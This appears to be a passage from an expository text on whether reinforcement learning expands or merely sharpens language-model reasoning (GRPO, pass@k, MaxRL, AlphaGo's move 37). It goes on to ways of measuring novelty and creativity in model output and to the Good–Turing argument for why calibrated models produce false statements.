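A *checker* is a procedure outside the model that tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. For a mathematics problem, it may compare the final answer with a known one. For a programming problem, it may run the code on test cases. The most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, perhaps 16.
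2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If one answer out of 16 is correct, the average reward is 0.0625. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. Every token in the correct answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of any mistake that the model made and later fixed.

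### What ideal training would do to a rare answer

Many versions of this training charge the model a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from where it started, as in the earlier calculation about preference training and jokes. Here the reward contains no bias towards typical text, so the best possible outcome is simpler:

P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y) × e^(reward(y)/β)

With β = 0.1, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while wrong answers keep their original probabilities. All the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. If the base model's correct answers have a total probability of 0.001, their new total is 22.03 / (22.03 + 0.999), or about 0.96. If they start with a total probability of one in a billion, their new total is only about 0.00002.

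Researchers usually measure such changes by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.001 and k = 1,024, it is about 64%. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average across the problems.

| Correct, before training | Correct, after ideal training | pass@1,024 before | pass@1,024 after |
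|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 64% | about 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.1% | about 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.0001% | 2% |

The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the ratio between common and rare ones stays the same. Wu and colleagues prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that pass@k can't fall for any k under this formula. If a trained model can no longer solve problems that it used to solve occasionally, its training has departed from the idealized formula.

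### Why an answer that never appears gives no signal

The formula applies when the reward of every possible answer is known, but in practice training uses only the rewards of the answers that the model samples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain the consequence for GRPO in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If all 16 sampled answers fail, the average reward is zero and so is every advantage, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. It also contributes nothing if all 16 succeed.

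At a success rate of 0.001, about one group in 63 contains a correct answer. At a success rate of one in a billion, about one group in 62 million does. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning from easier problems, which may make the correct answer even less likely.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, describe how this can happen even between two good options. They show that the average update to an option is proportional to its current probability, so the probability of a good option that the model already favours grows quickly, while that of a better one it seldom tries hardly changes. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the favourite's may grow partly at the expense of the better option's.

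### The case for sharpening

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforcement-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

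A model given many attempts might reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such questions it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a 2024 competition exam, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the counts were five of six and four of six, respectively, leaving out one unclear case. The samples were small, but in most cases the models had not solved the question by luck alone.

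Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. One of them, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had gone through an unusually long run of reinforcement learning designed to encourage exploration. It solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved in thousands of attempts, but it no longer solved 175 that the starting model had. (The literature calls the starting model the "base model", but this one had already learned from the written reasoning of a larger model.)

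The gains in reliability were still large. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although the starting model and the trained one both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, first-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained one 30%.

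Post-training doesn't always narrow a model in this way. Wu and colleagues also trained one starting model in two ways on the same collection of problems, then measured how many test problems each version could solve within 256 attempts. The version trained to imitate worked solutions solved at least as many as the starting model on all six test sets, while the version trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer on four of them.

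The pattern still appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall equals one problem in thirty, so it is weak evidence by itself.

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce similar gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of one token at a time.

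Suppose a model can begin its answer with A or B. A has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer. B has a probability of 60% but leads to three different answers, with overall probabilities of 25%, 25% and 10%. The answer that begins with A is the most probable of the four. Squaring the probabilities of the four answers and rescaling them raises its probability from 40% to 54%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities of the openings instead, which favours B and lowers the probability of the answer that begins with A to 31%. In a mathematics problem, B might be an opening that looks promising but leads to many different dead ends.

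Nobody can list every possible answer to a real question, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, depending mainly on which version the model assigns a higher probability. It repeats these steps many times as the answer grows. The procedure uses no training, no checker and no example problems.

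With three small models, the method came close to GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems like those in the GRPO training data. It did better than GRPO on HumanEval, a programming test outside that training. It also kept more variety across repeated attempts. The same operation made the jokes more conventional in the earlier calculation, but it helps in mathematics if a model's more probable solutions are more often correct. The two methods may find different solutions despite their similar scores, but the results show that a large gain in accuracy doesn't have to involve new knowledge.

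Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that training had apparently fixed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them after reinforcement learning, but had got them wrong before it when always choosing the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the original model, it solved all 29. A single sampled answer was correct 23.5% of the time on average, so this result is not very surprising, and one wrong answer is poor evidence that a problem is beyond a model.

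The same study found that much of the early gain in another small model came from formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format changed much less. Amplifying a few of the untrained model's internal features, mostly ones related to layout and solution steps, reproduced most of the gain without training. Longer training also improved the reasoning, raising accuracy in any format from 30% to about 41% over 2,000 further steps.

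The habits associated with reasoning models may predate reinforcement learning. According to the literature reviewed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models already check their work and backtrack to correct mistakes, and training mainly teaches them when to do so. One study it cites recovered much of the gain in Qwen3 just by starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright".

### The case for expansion

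Training has worked on some problems that the starting model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems that is a successor to *OMEGA*. Some are based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, a program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

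Qwen3-4B, the starting model, failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, did not improve it. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. Scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with hardly any complete solutions. From there, the researchers switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved 100% of the test puzzles.

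The model's initial chance of success may not have been zero. If it was the same for every puzzle, 12,800 failures in a row are consistent with a rate as high as about one in 4,300, which the formula for ideal training would raise to 84%. But at one in 4,300, a hundred steps of the unsuccessful all-or-nothing training, with 768 attempts per step, would have produced about 18 correct programs. The true rate was probably lower, unless 18 scattered successes were too few to teach the model anything.

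Partial credit could make such a difference because it rewards progress that earns nothing under an all-or-nothing checker. Imagine a program that needs five parts, each of which the model gets right 1% of the time. It gets all five right together once in ten billion attempts. If the checker can reward each part separately, the model needs only about a hundred attempts to find an example of each, and training can make the parts common one after another. At every stage the model learns from something it already does occasionally, but it ends up writing programs it would almost never have written at the start. So even if each update only sharpens the current model, it doesn't follow that a long series of updates only sharpens the first one.

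In a separate set of DELTA tasks, models wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, they did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of skills they had practised separately, but badly when a problem required a different kind of solution, for example when a special starting position made the ball repeat its path exactly. *OMEGA* had found the same weakness.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, tested whether trained models could solve ordinary school-level mathematics problems that their starting models could not. From more than 53,000 candidate problems, they collected 181 that at least one of their small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They then measured how many of a starting model's unsolved problems its trained version could solve within the same number of attempts.

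| Training | Previously unsolved problems now solved |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, three models with 1.5 billion parameters | 5% to 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion | 21% |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning, two models with 4 and 8 billion | 59% and 66% |

The models that imitated a stronger one had different starting points and different training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the methods, but it shows that small models can learn to solve many of these problems after seeing suitable reasoning. The problems' difficulty for people also explains little about the results. GPT-5, which rated the problems on a scale meant to match human judgement, gave them a median difficulty of 4 out of 10. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for reinforcement learning may be finding good solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model's training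 method encouraged more varied attempts, which may help to explain its better result.

Changing what the training emphasises also helps. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the fact that standard training maximises the average success rate, so raising one problem from 1% to 2% counts for no more than raising another from 80% to 81%. The new method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the logarithm of the success rate instead. Doubling a success rate then counts equally whether it starts at 1% or 40%. The two aims are related by a series:

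log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here p is the success rate on a problem, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Standard training uses only the first term. The later terms matter most when successes are rare. Including them takes only a tiny change in practice. The program divides the total contribution of the correct answers by the number of correct answers instead of the number of attempts, so a single success among 16 attempts counts 16 times as much.

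On four mathematics tests with two Qwen3 models, MaxRL raised pass@k above the starting model's in seven out of eight cases, whereas GRPO lowered it at large k. So part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found comes from the particular objective rather than from learning from rewards in general. MaxRL still can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails, because it has no correct answers to average.

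Cai and colleagues address those problems with a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sample 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model can solve. They then train it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method works well, but it doesn't show that rewards alone can extend what a model can do, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas.

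### A test with a known prior

Nobody knows exactly which outputs were probable for a commercial model before its reinforcement learning. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 9 million text games they generated themselves.

In one such game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works four times out of five and the hammer does nothing. In some games the rule has changed, and the key never works but the hammer does. If the rule changes in 5% of games, then by Bayes' rule one failure with the key raises the probability of a changed rule from 5% to 21%, and a second failure raises it to 57%. The simulated player in the training games switched to the hammer with these probabilities, and the models learned to switch at nearly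 the same rates, 22% and 56%.

The best policy is to switch only when the probability that the rule has changed exceeds about 44%, which happens after two failures but not after one. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards this policy. They switched less often after one failure (10% of the time) and more often after two (77%). Although the key was usually the right tool, rewards didn't teach the models to keep using the key however often it failed.

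But when the researchers limited early switching to at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 training runs learned it. Instead, training reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by estimating how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch. With about 10 such groups over the whole run, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half of them did, and with 80, nine out of ten. This also explains why very large groups worked badly. Of ten runs that divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 256, one succeeded, compared with nine out of ten with groups of four. A second success in the same group adds little, so successes help more when they are spread over many groups.

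The prediction held for the switch that no run had learned. With four or eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned it, so the earlier failures came from too little training rather than a limit on what the models could discover. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original training to have an even chance of being learned.

Reinforcement learning can make an answer more likely even when the model never samples it and so gets no direct signal from it. In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool, or for none of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, and applied it to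 an obstacle where it had never been rewarded for switching. These are tiny models in a simple game, with at most 85 million parameters. But if large models generalise in a similar way, practice on problems they can solve might make them more likely to find a solution to an unsolved one.

Yao and colleagues expect longer training to help for a different reason. Once the model's most likely option is close to certain, its probability can barely rise further, and an occasional success with a better option can start to shift probability towards that one. They illustrate this with a simple simulation, but a real model did worse with more training. When Wu and colleagues followed one model through 300 steps, the number of newly solved olympiad problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, while the number of lost problems rose from 22 to 61. A longer run might have reached the stage where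 better options gain probability, but more training doesn't guarantee it.

### What pass@k can show about new reasoning

Much of the disagreement depends on treating pass@k as a measure of what a model can do. Failing every attempt only puts an upper limit on a model's chance of success. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, one can be 95% confident that the chance is below about one in 2,700. Ideal training with β = 0.1 would raise the probability of an answer at that limit to nearly 90%. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never appear in 1,024 attempts before this training, but almost always would afterwards. So a trained model can solve problems that its starting model never solved in any test, by sharpening alone.

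Testing only problems that the base model failed to solve also makes training seem to expand its abilities more than it does. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will fail 1,024 times in a row about 60% of the time, and the problem will then count as unsolved. Without any training, the same model would have about a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024 attempts. This may account for some of the smaller gains in *MATH-Beyond*, but it is unlikely to explain the 66% gain.

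Correct answers can also come from bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. It would have a pass@1,024 of 64% and a pass@8,192 of more than 99.9%. Wu and colleagues report that on the 2024 AIME problems, one starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and its trained version reached 83.3%. Language models don't guess every number equally often, but with this many attempts, a higher score may partly reflect more scattered guesses. Yue and colleagues' hand checks help address this problem, as do their programming tests, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of test cases by luck.

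*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) identifies another way scores can mislead. A trained model may score higher just because it finishes more of its answers within the token limit. The study therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong, and it found few such gains. This deals with unfinished answers, but eight attempts are not many. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

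The conclusion also depends on the choice of k. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. By that standard, no training could add anything. They answer that their base models succeed at realistic values such as 128 or 1,024. That is reasonable if the question is what someone with a moderate budget and a way to check answers could get from the model, but it makes the "boundary" of a model's reasoning depend on the price of computing.

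Pass@k also measures only whether a model solves a problem, so a model might find a new method for a problem it could already solve without changing its score. To show that training had produced new reasoning, researchers would have to compare the solutions and estimate how probable the decisive steps were before training. The key-and-hammer games allowed something close to this, because the researchers could calculate the probability of each action.

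The distinction matters less to users who have no way to check answers. A user who gets only one answer benefits a great deal if the chance that it is correct rises from 0.001 to 0.96. Even if this is only sharpening, an idea the model would almost never have produced becomes its usual answer.

### Search and AlphaGo's move 37

Reinforcement learning changes the model, whereas a search can leave it unchanged and use more computation to generate and evaluate candidates. The simplest search is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one that scores best. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-N works if, and only if, the model gives good answers enough probability, a property the paper calls coverage. It also shows that next-token prediction tends to give a model good coverage of the kinds of answers in its training data, even when its predictions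 of whole texts look poor by the usual measure. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion still needs about a billion samples.

A search can do much better if it evaluates unfinished work. The most famous example is from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where an expert would hardly ever have played at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind's researchers found that AlphaGo's model of human play had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand.

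David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described how AlphaGo works in *Nature* that year. One neural network had learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict the next move, which gave the program a prior. A second network had learned from games that the program played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. For each real move, the program simulated a large number of continuations. At each step of a simulation it chose the move with the highest value of

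Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result in the simulations so far, P is its prior probability, N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number of those simulations that included the move, and c is a constant.

Suppose c = 5 and 10,000 simulations have reached a position. A popular move with a prior of 0.3, which the program has already tried 5,000 times, gets a bonus of 0.03. An untried move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.05, so if Q is the same for both, the program will try the unlikely move. After nine trials that move's bonus is only 0.005, and it needs good results for the program to keep trying it. The prior determines how soon the program tries a move, and the simulation results increasingly determine whether the program plays that move.

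Move 37 clearly shows that a system with a prior learned from people can make moves that people probably wouldn't. It is less helpful as a model of how ideas are discovered in general. The board had about 325 empty points at that stage, so a player choosing at random would have picked the move about 30 times as often as the model of human play. The move was easy to find but hard to recognise as good. In mathematics or science, nobody can list all the possible next ideas, and a partly developed idea is much harder to evaluate than a position in Go.

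AlphaGo's designers found a trade-off similar to the one Yue and colleagues reported. Reinforcement learning had produced a stronger version of the move-predicting network, but the search worked better with the version trained only to imitate people. They suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search works better when the network leaves it some alternatives to evaluate.

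Go programs turned out not to need a prior learned from human games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In self-play, one side wins every game, however badly both sides play, so the program always has a success to learn from, and its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. Most reasoning problems lack these advantages. A model working on a very hard theorem may fail in every attempt and learn nothing, unless somebody supplies partial credit, easier problems or a checker for intermediate results.

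Lee Sedol won the fourth game, AlphaGo's only loss of the match, with an unexpected move. AlphaGo's model of human play had also given that move a probability of about one in ten thousand, and the program failed to prepare for it.

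## How to tell whether an output is new, and why new outputs are often false

AlphaGo's designers could show that move 37 was both unlikely and good, which is much harder to do for text. To find out whether a sentence is new, researchers have to search billions or trillions of words of training data. If they don't find the sentence there, it may express an original idea, restate an old one, or be nonsense.

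### Counting new phrases

The simplest method is to measure what share of an output's *n-grams*, or sequences of n consecutive words or tokens, never appear in the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates this with letters in place of words. Suppose the training data contains only "hello" and "world", and a model writes "lloyd". One of its five letters is new (y), as are two of its four pairs (oy and yd), two of its three triples, and both of its sequences of four. Longer sequences are more likely to be new whether a model or a person writes them, so a model's figures are only informative when compared with those for human writing.

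McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of tests called RAVEN. They gave GPT-2 and three smaller models the openings of texts outside the training data, had each model write about 1,000 more words, and compared the results with the original human-written continuations.

In text from the three smaller models, which were trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. Among word triples, 17% to 22% were new in the models' text and 31% in the human text. Phrases longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text. In one of the models, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence. GPT-2 also coined words, such as "IKEA-ness".

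But the models sometimes copied long passages, and GPT-2 reproduced several of over 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues think this happens mainly with text that appears many times in the training data. The Wikipedia data included 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition. A 100-word passage that all three smaller models reproduced appears 56 times in that data.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with the Pythia models and their training set of 334 billion tokens. For the human comparison, they first tried held-out text from the same collection, but a quarter of those documents shared a 50-token passage with the training data. They then switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the collection was complete.

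| Length of phrase | New in text by Pythia-12B | New in text by people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

This reverses the RAVEN result. The model's short phrases are new slightly more often than people's, and its long ones less often. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may be responsible, but differences in method probably matter too. RAVEN's human text came from the same collections as the training data, so shared boilerplate could have made people's long phrases look copied. RAVEN also limited the models to the 40 most probable words at each step. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia in similar ways, its short phrases were new less often than people's, as in RAVEN.

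Other settings also had large effects. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of Pythia's ten-token phrases were new. A search for the most probable whole text, keeping eight candidates at each step, produced a document containing a 408-token passage from the training data. Much of what Pythia copied was standard text, such as a software licence, that appears in the data thousands of times.

Larger models also copied more. For each token a model wrote, Merrill and colleagues found the longest phrase ending there that also occurred in the training data. The average length rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, to 6.2 for the largest. The average for people was 4.7, so by this measure the smallest model is more original than human writers. Readers would probably not prefer its writing, which is a good reason not to treat the measure as a score for creativity.

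McCoy and colleagues found that every setting that made text more novel also lowered its quality. However, they measured quality by how predictable the text was to another language model, which comes close to assuming the trade-off, as Cropley did in his formula for creativity. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and chose it because they had 336 combinations of model and settings to compare, too many for human judges.

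### The gap between professional writers and models

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine results for phrases of different lengths into one number, the Creativity Index. They search 900 million web documents for every phrase of at least L words in a text, then calculate the share of the text's words that are not in any matching phrase. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of values of L.

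Suppose the longest match in a twelve-word sentence is a run of seven words. When L is 5, 6 or 7, five of the twelve words are outside the match, a share of 0.42. When L is 8, nothing matches and the share is 1. The index for these four values of L is 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.42 + 1, or about 2.25. A sentence with no matches would score 4.

Professional writers and famous speakers scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The gap was 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made almost no difference. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels roughly doubled to 102.5%, so the models' content was less unusual too, not just their wording.

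Training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted as well. This suggests that the training changed the models' style more than their content.

Lu and colleagues say they intentionally compared models with some of the best human writing. Things other than creativity can also raise a text's score on the index. Classic novels scored 21.6% higher than popular young adult fiction, but the researchers point out that older English is harder to piece together from modern web pages.

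This method is hard to use on newer models. GPT-4's training data was partly private and more recent than the web collection, so the researchers compared its writing with text from three other language models. People scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. But this comparison mostly measures how similar models are to each other, and the earlier comparisons of many answers had already shown that they are similar.

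### Why new wording is not a new idea

A program that measures originality by counting new phrases can rank a restated idea above a new one. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. "Most stomach ulcers come from bacteria" differs by one ordinary word from "Most stomach ulcers come from stress," but it expressed an idea that later won Barry Marshall and Robin Warren a Nobel Prize. "Worry chews little tunnels through the belly's wallpaper" only repeats the accepted view, but the program would score it as the most original of the three because nearly every phrase in it would have been new.

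*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested phrase counts against the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers read short passages of fiction by people and models, and marked whether each expression made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

Each increase of one standard deviation in the novelty of the wording nearly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. But about 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter were not judged creative. GPT-5, for example, described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which the writers thought did not fit. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", by a human author, which one writer praised for its foreshadowing. Foreshadowing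 depends on the rest of the story, which is not part of a phrase count.

In text from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, more novel wording also tended to fit its context less well, but this was not true of text by people. In a follow-up, the odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for people. That figure is very rough because each model wrote only five passages.

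### Putting originality and quality together

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, score a text's originality and its quality separately, each from 0 to 1, and then combine them. Originality is the share of the text's phrases that never appear in the model's own training data. GPT-4o rates the quality. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

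A garbled poem with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5, but its harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. A decent poem with 0.5 for each has a harmonic mean of 0.5. Unlike Cropley's formula, the harmonic mean lets a text score highly on both originality and quality.

One task was to write a single line of poetry to a given instruction. The results for phrases of length five, averaged over 250 instructions, were:

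| Source of the lines | Quality | Originality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference lines from the dataset | 0.626 | 0.358 | 0.363 |
| OLMo-7B, base model | 0.394 | 0.413 | 0.258 |
| OLMo-7B after post-training | 0.617 | 0.705 | 0.594 |

The novelty scores in the last column are lower than the formula would give if applied to the averages in the other two columns. For the base model, it would give 0.40. The program calculates novelty separately for each line, so the difference means that many lines were original or good but not both.

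After post-training, the model beat the reference lines. It still did worse than the references at solving practical problems with household objects (0.560 compared with 0.728), mainly because its solutions often didn't work. In a third task, completing children's stories, the base model also scored slightly below the references. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so this result doesn't compare the model with people.

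Larger models scored higher on originality and quality combined, usually because their quality was better. Raising the temperature increased novelty at first, then reduced it as the text became incoherent. Asking models to be original raised novelty slightly in poems and stories but lowered it in the practical problems.

The finding that post-training increases originality conflicts with the 30.1% fall in the Creativity Index. Padmakumar and colleagues think the results may differ because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of web text. Padmakumar and colleagues also had only one pair of models to compare. Another weakness is that GPT-4o's ratings agreed only moderately with people's, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.62.

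### Tasks with a fully known training set

Researchers don't need to judge the quality of outputs if exact rules determine which ones are valid. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four tasks with such rules in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. They knew every training example and could recognise every valid new output.

Two of the tasks represent combinational creativity. The researchers had puns in mind, such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer works because it is connected to both shoes and spies.

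- In *sibling discovery*, the researchers invent a network of parents and children. The model trains on examples that list two children and then the parent they share, and it has to produce new examples.
- In *triangle discovery*, the model has to name three points that are all linked to one another.

The other two represent exploratory creativity.

- In *circle construction*, the model writes a jumbled list of links that someone could rearrange into a single closed loop.
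- In *line construction*, the links have to form a single open chain.

In these two tasks, a list counts as new only if the order of its links follows a new pattern, so replacing the names in an old list isn't enough.

The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training set and different from one another. If 600 of a model's 1,000 outputs copy training examples, 100 break the rules and 50 repeat other new outputs, the remaining 250 count and the score is 25%.

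Next-token training does poorly here because the model can learn a shortcut. In sibling discovery, the parent comes last in each example, but the easiest way to invent an example is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. The model never has to learn this in training, because both children are already in its context when it predicts the parent, and it only needs to find the parent they share. It then has to learn to predict the second child from the first without first choosing a parent.

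The shortcut takes far more data, because the model has to learn something about pairs of siblings. A model that plans the parent only has to learn the links between parents and children. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, there are 5,000 links but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with training in which the model predicts all the tokens of an example at once, without seeing the earlier ones, which removes the shortcut. For Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, scores on the two discovery tasks rose almost fivefold. The models trained on next tokens failed mainly by repeating training examples, not by breaking the rules.

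They also changed the source of randomness by putting a meaningless random string before each training example, then giving the trained model new random strings in the test. The model produced varied and original outputs even when it always chose the most probable token. Without the strings, Gemma produced almost no valid new outputs at any ordinary temperature. The researchers suspect that a random start lets a model settle on one idea, whereas sampling at each token requires it to track many possible ideas at once. They don't yet understand why arbitrary strings work. Luo and colleagues' random nouns had a similar effect on GPT-5.1 without any special training.

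These results are evidence that next-token training can make a model less original than its data requires, but not that it must. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows, and they studied only small models that answer immediately. A reasoning model could write down the parent before the children, which would remove the difficulty. They didn't test this, but they doubt that writing out candidates is efficient when there are very many.

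### Estimating what the training data leaves out

In sibling discovery, a model that has learned the links can work out which unseen examples are valid. But many facts can't be inferred this way. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a new statement about it is probably wrong. The theory of *missing mass* makes this precise. The missing mass is the total probability of true statements that never appeared in the training data.

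Although the missing statements are unknown, their total probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 statements drawn at random from what people write about a subject, and 200 of them occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after wartime work with Alan Turing, is simply

missing mass ≈ statements seen once / all statements drawn = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

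So there is about a 20% chance that the next statement drawn will not be in the training data. This is because a statement picked at random from the 1,000 is missing from the other 999 only if it occurs once, and 200 of the 1,000 do. If every statement occurred many times, the collection would probably be nearly complete.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this estimate to explain why base models produce made-up statements. The argument applies to *calibrated* models, meaning that the statements a model assigns a given probability occur in real text with that probability on average. Such a model has to assign roughly the missing 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false, and the false ones greatly outnumber the true, nearly all of that share goes to false statements.

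In the simplest version of their theorem, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training statements. With 1,000 statements, the last term is 0.22, which is more than the 20%, so the theorem sets no minimum rate of false statements. With a million statements, of which 200,000 occur once, the last term is 0.007. If there are also a million possible falsehoods for each truth, a perfectly calibrated model produces false statements at least 19% of the time.

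The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one statement of the relevant kind, and everything in the training data is true.
- There are far more false statements than true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

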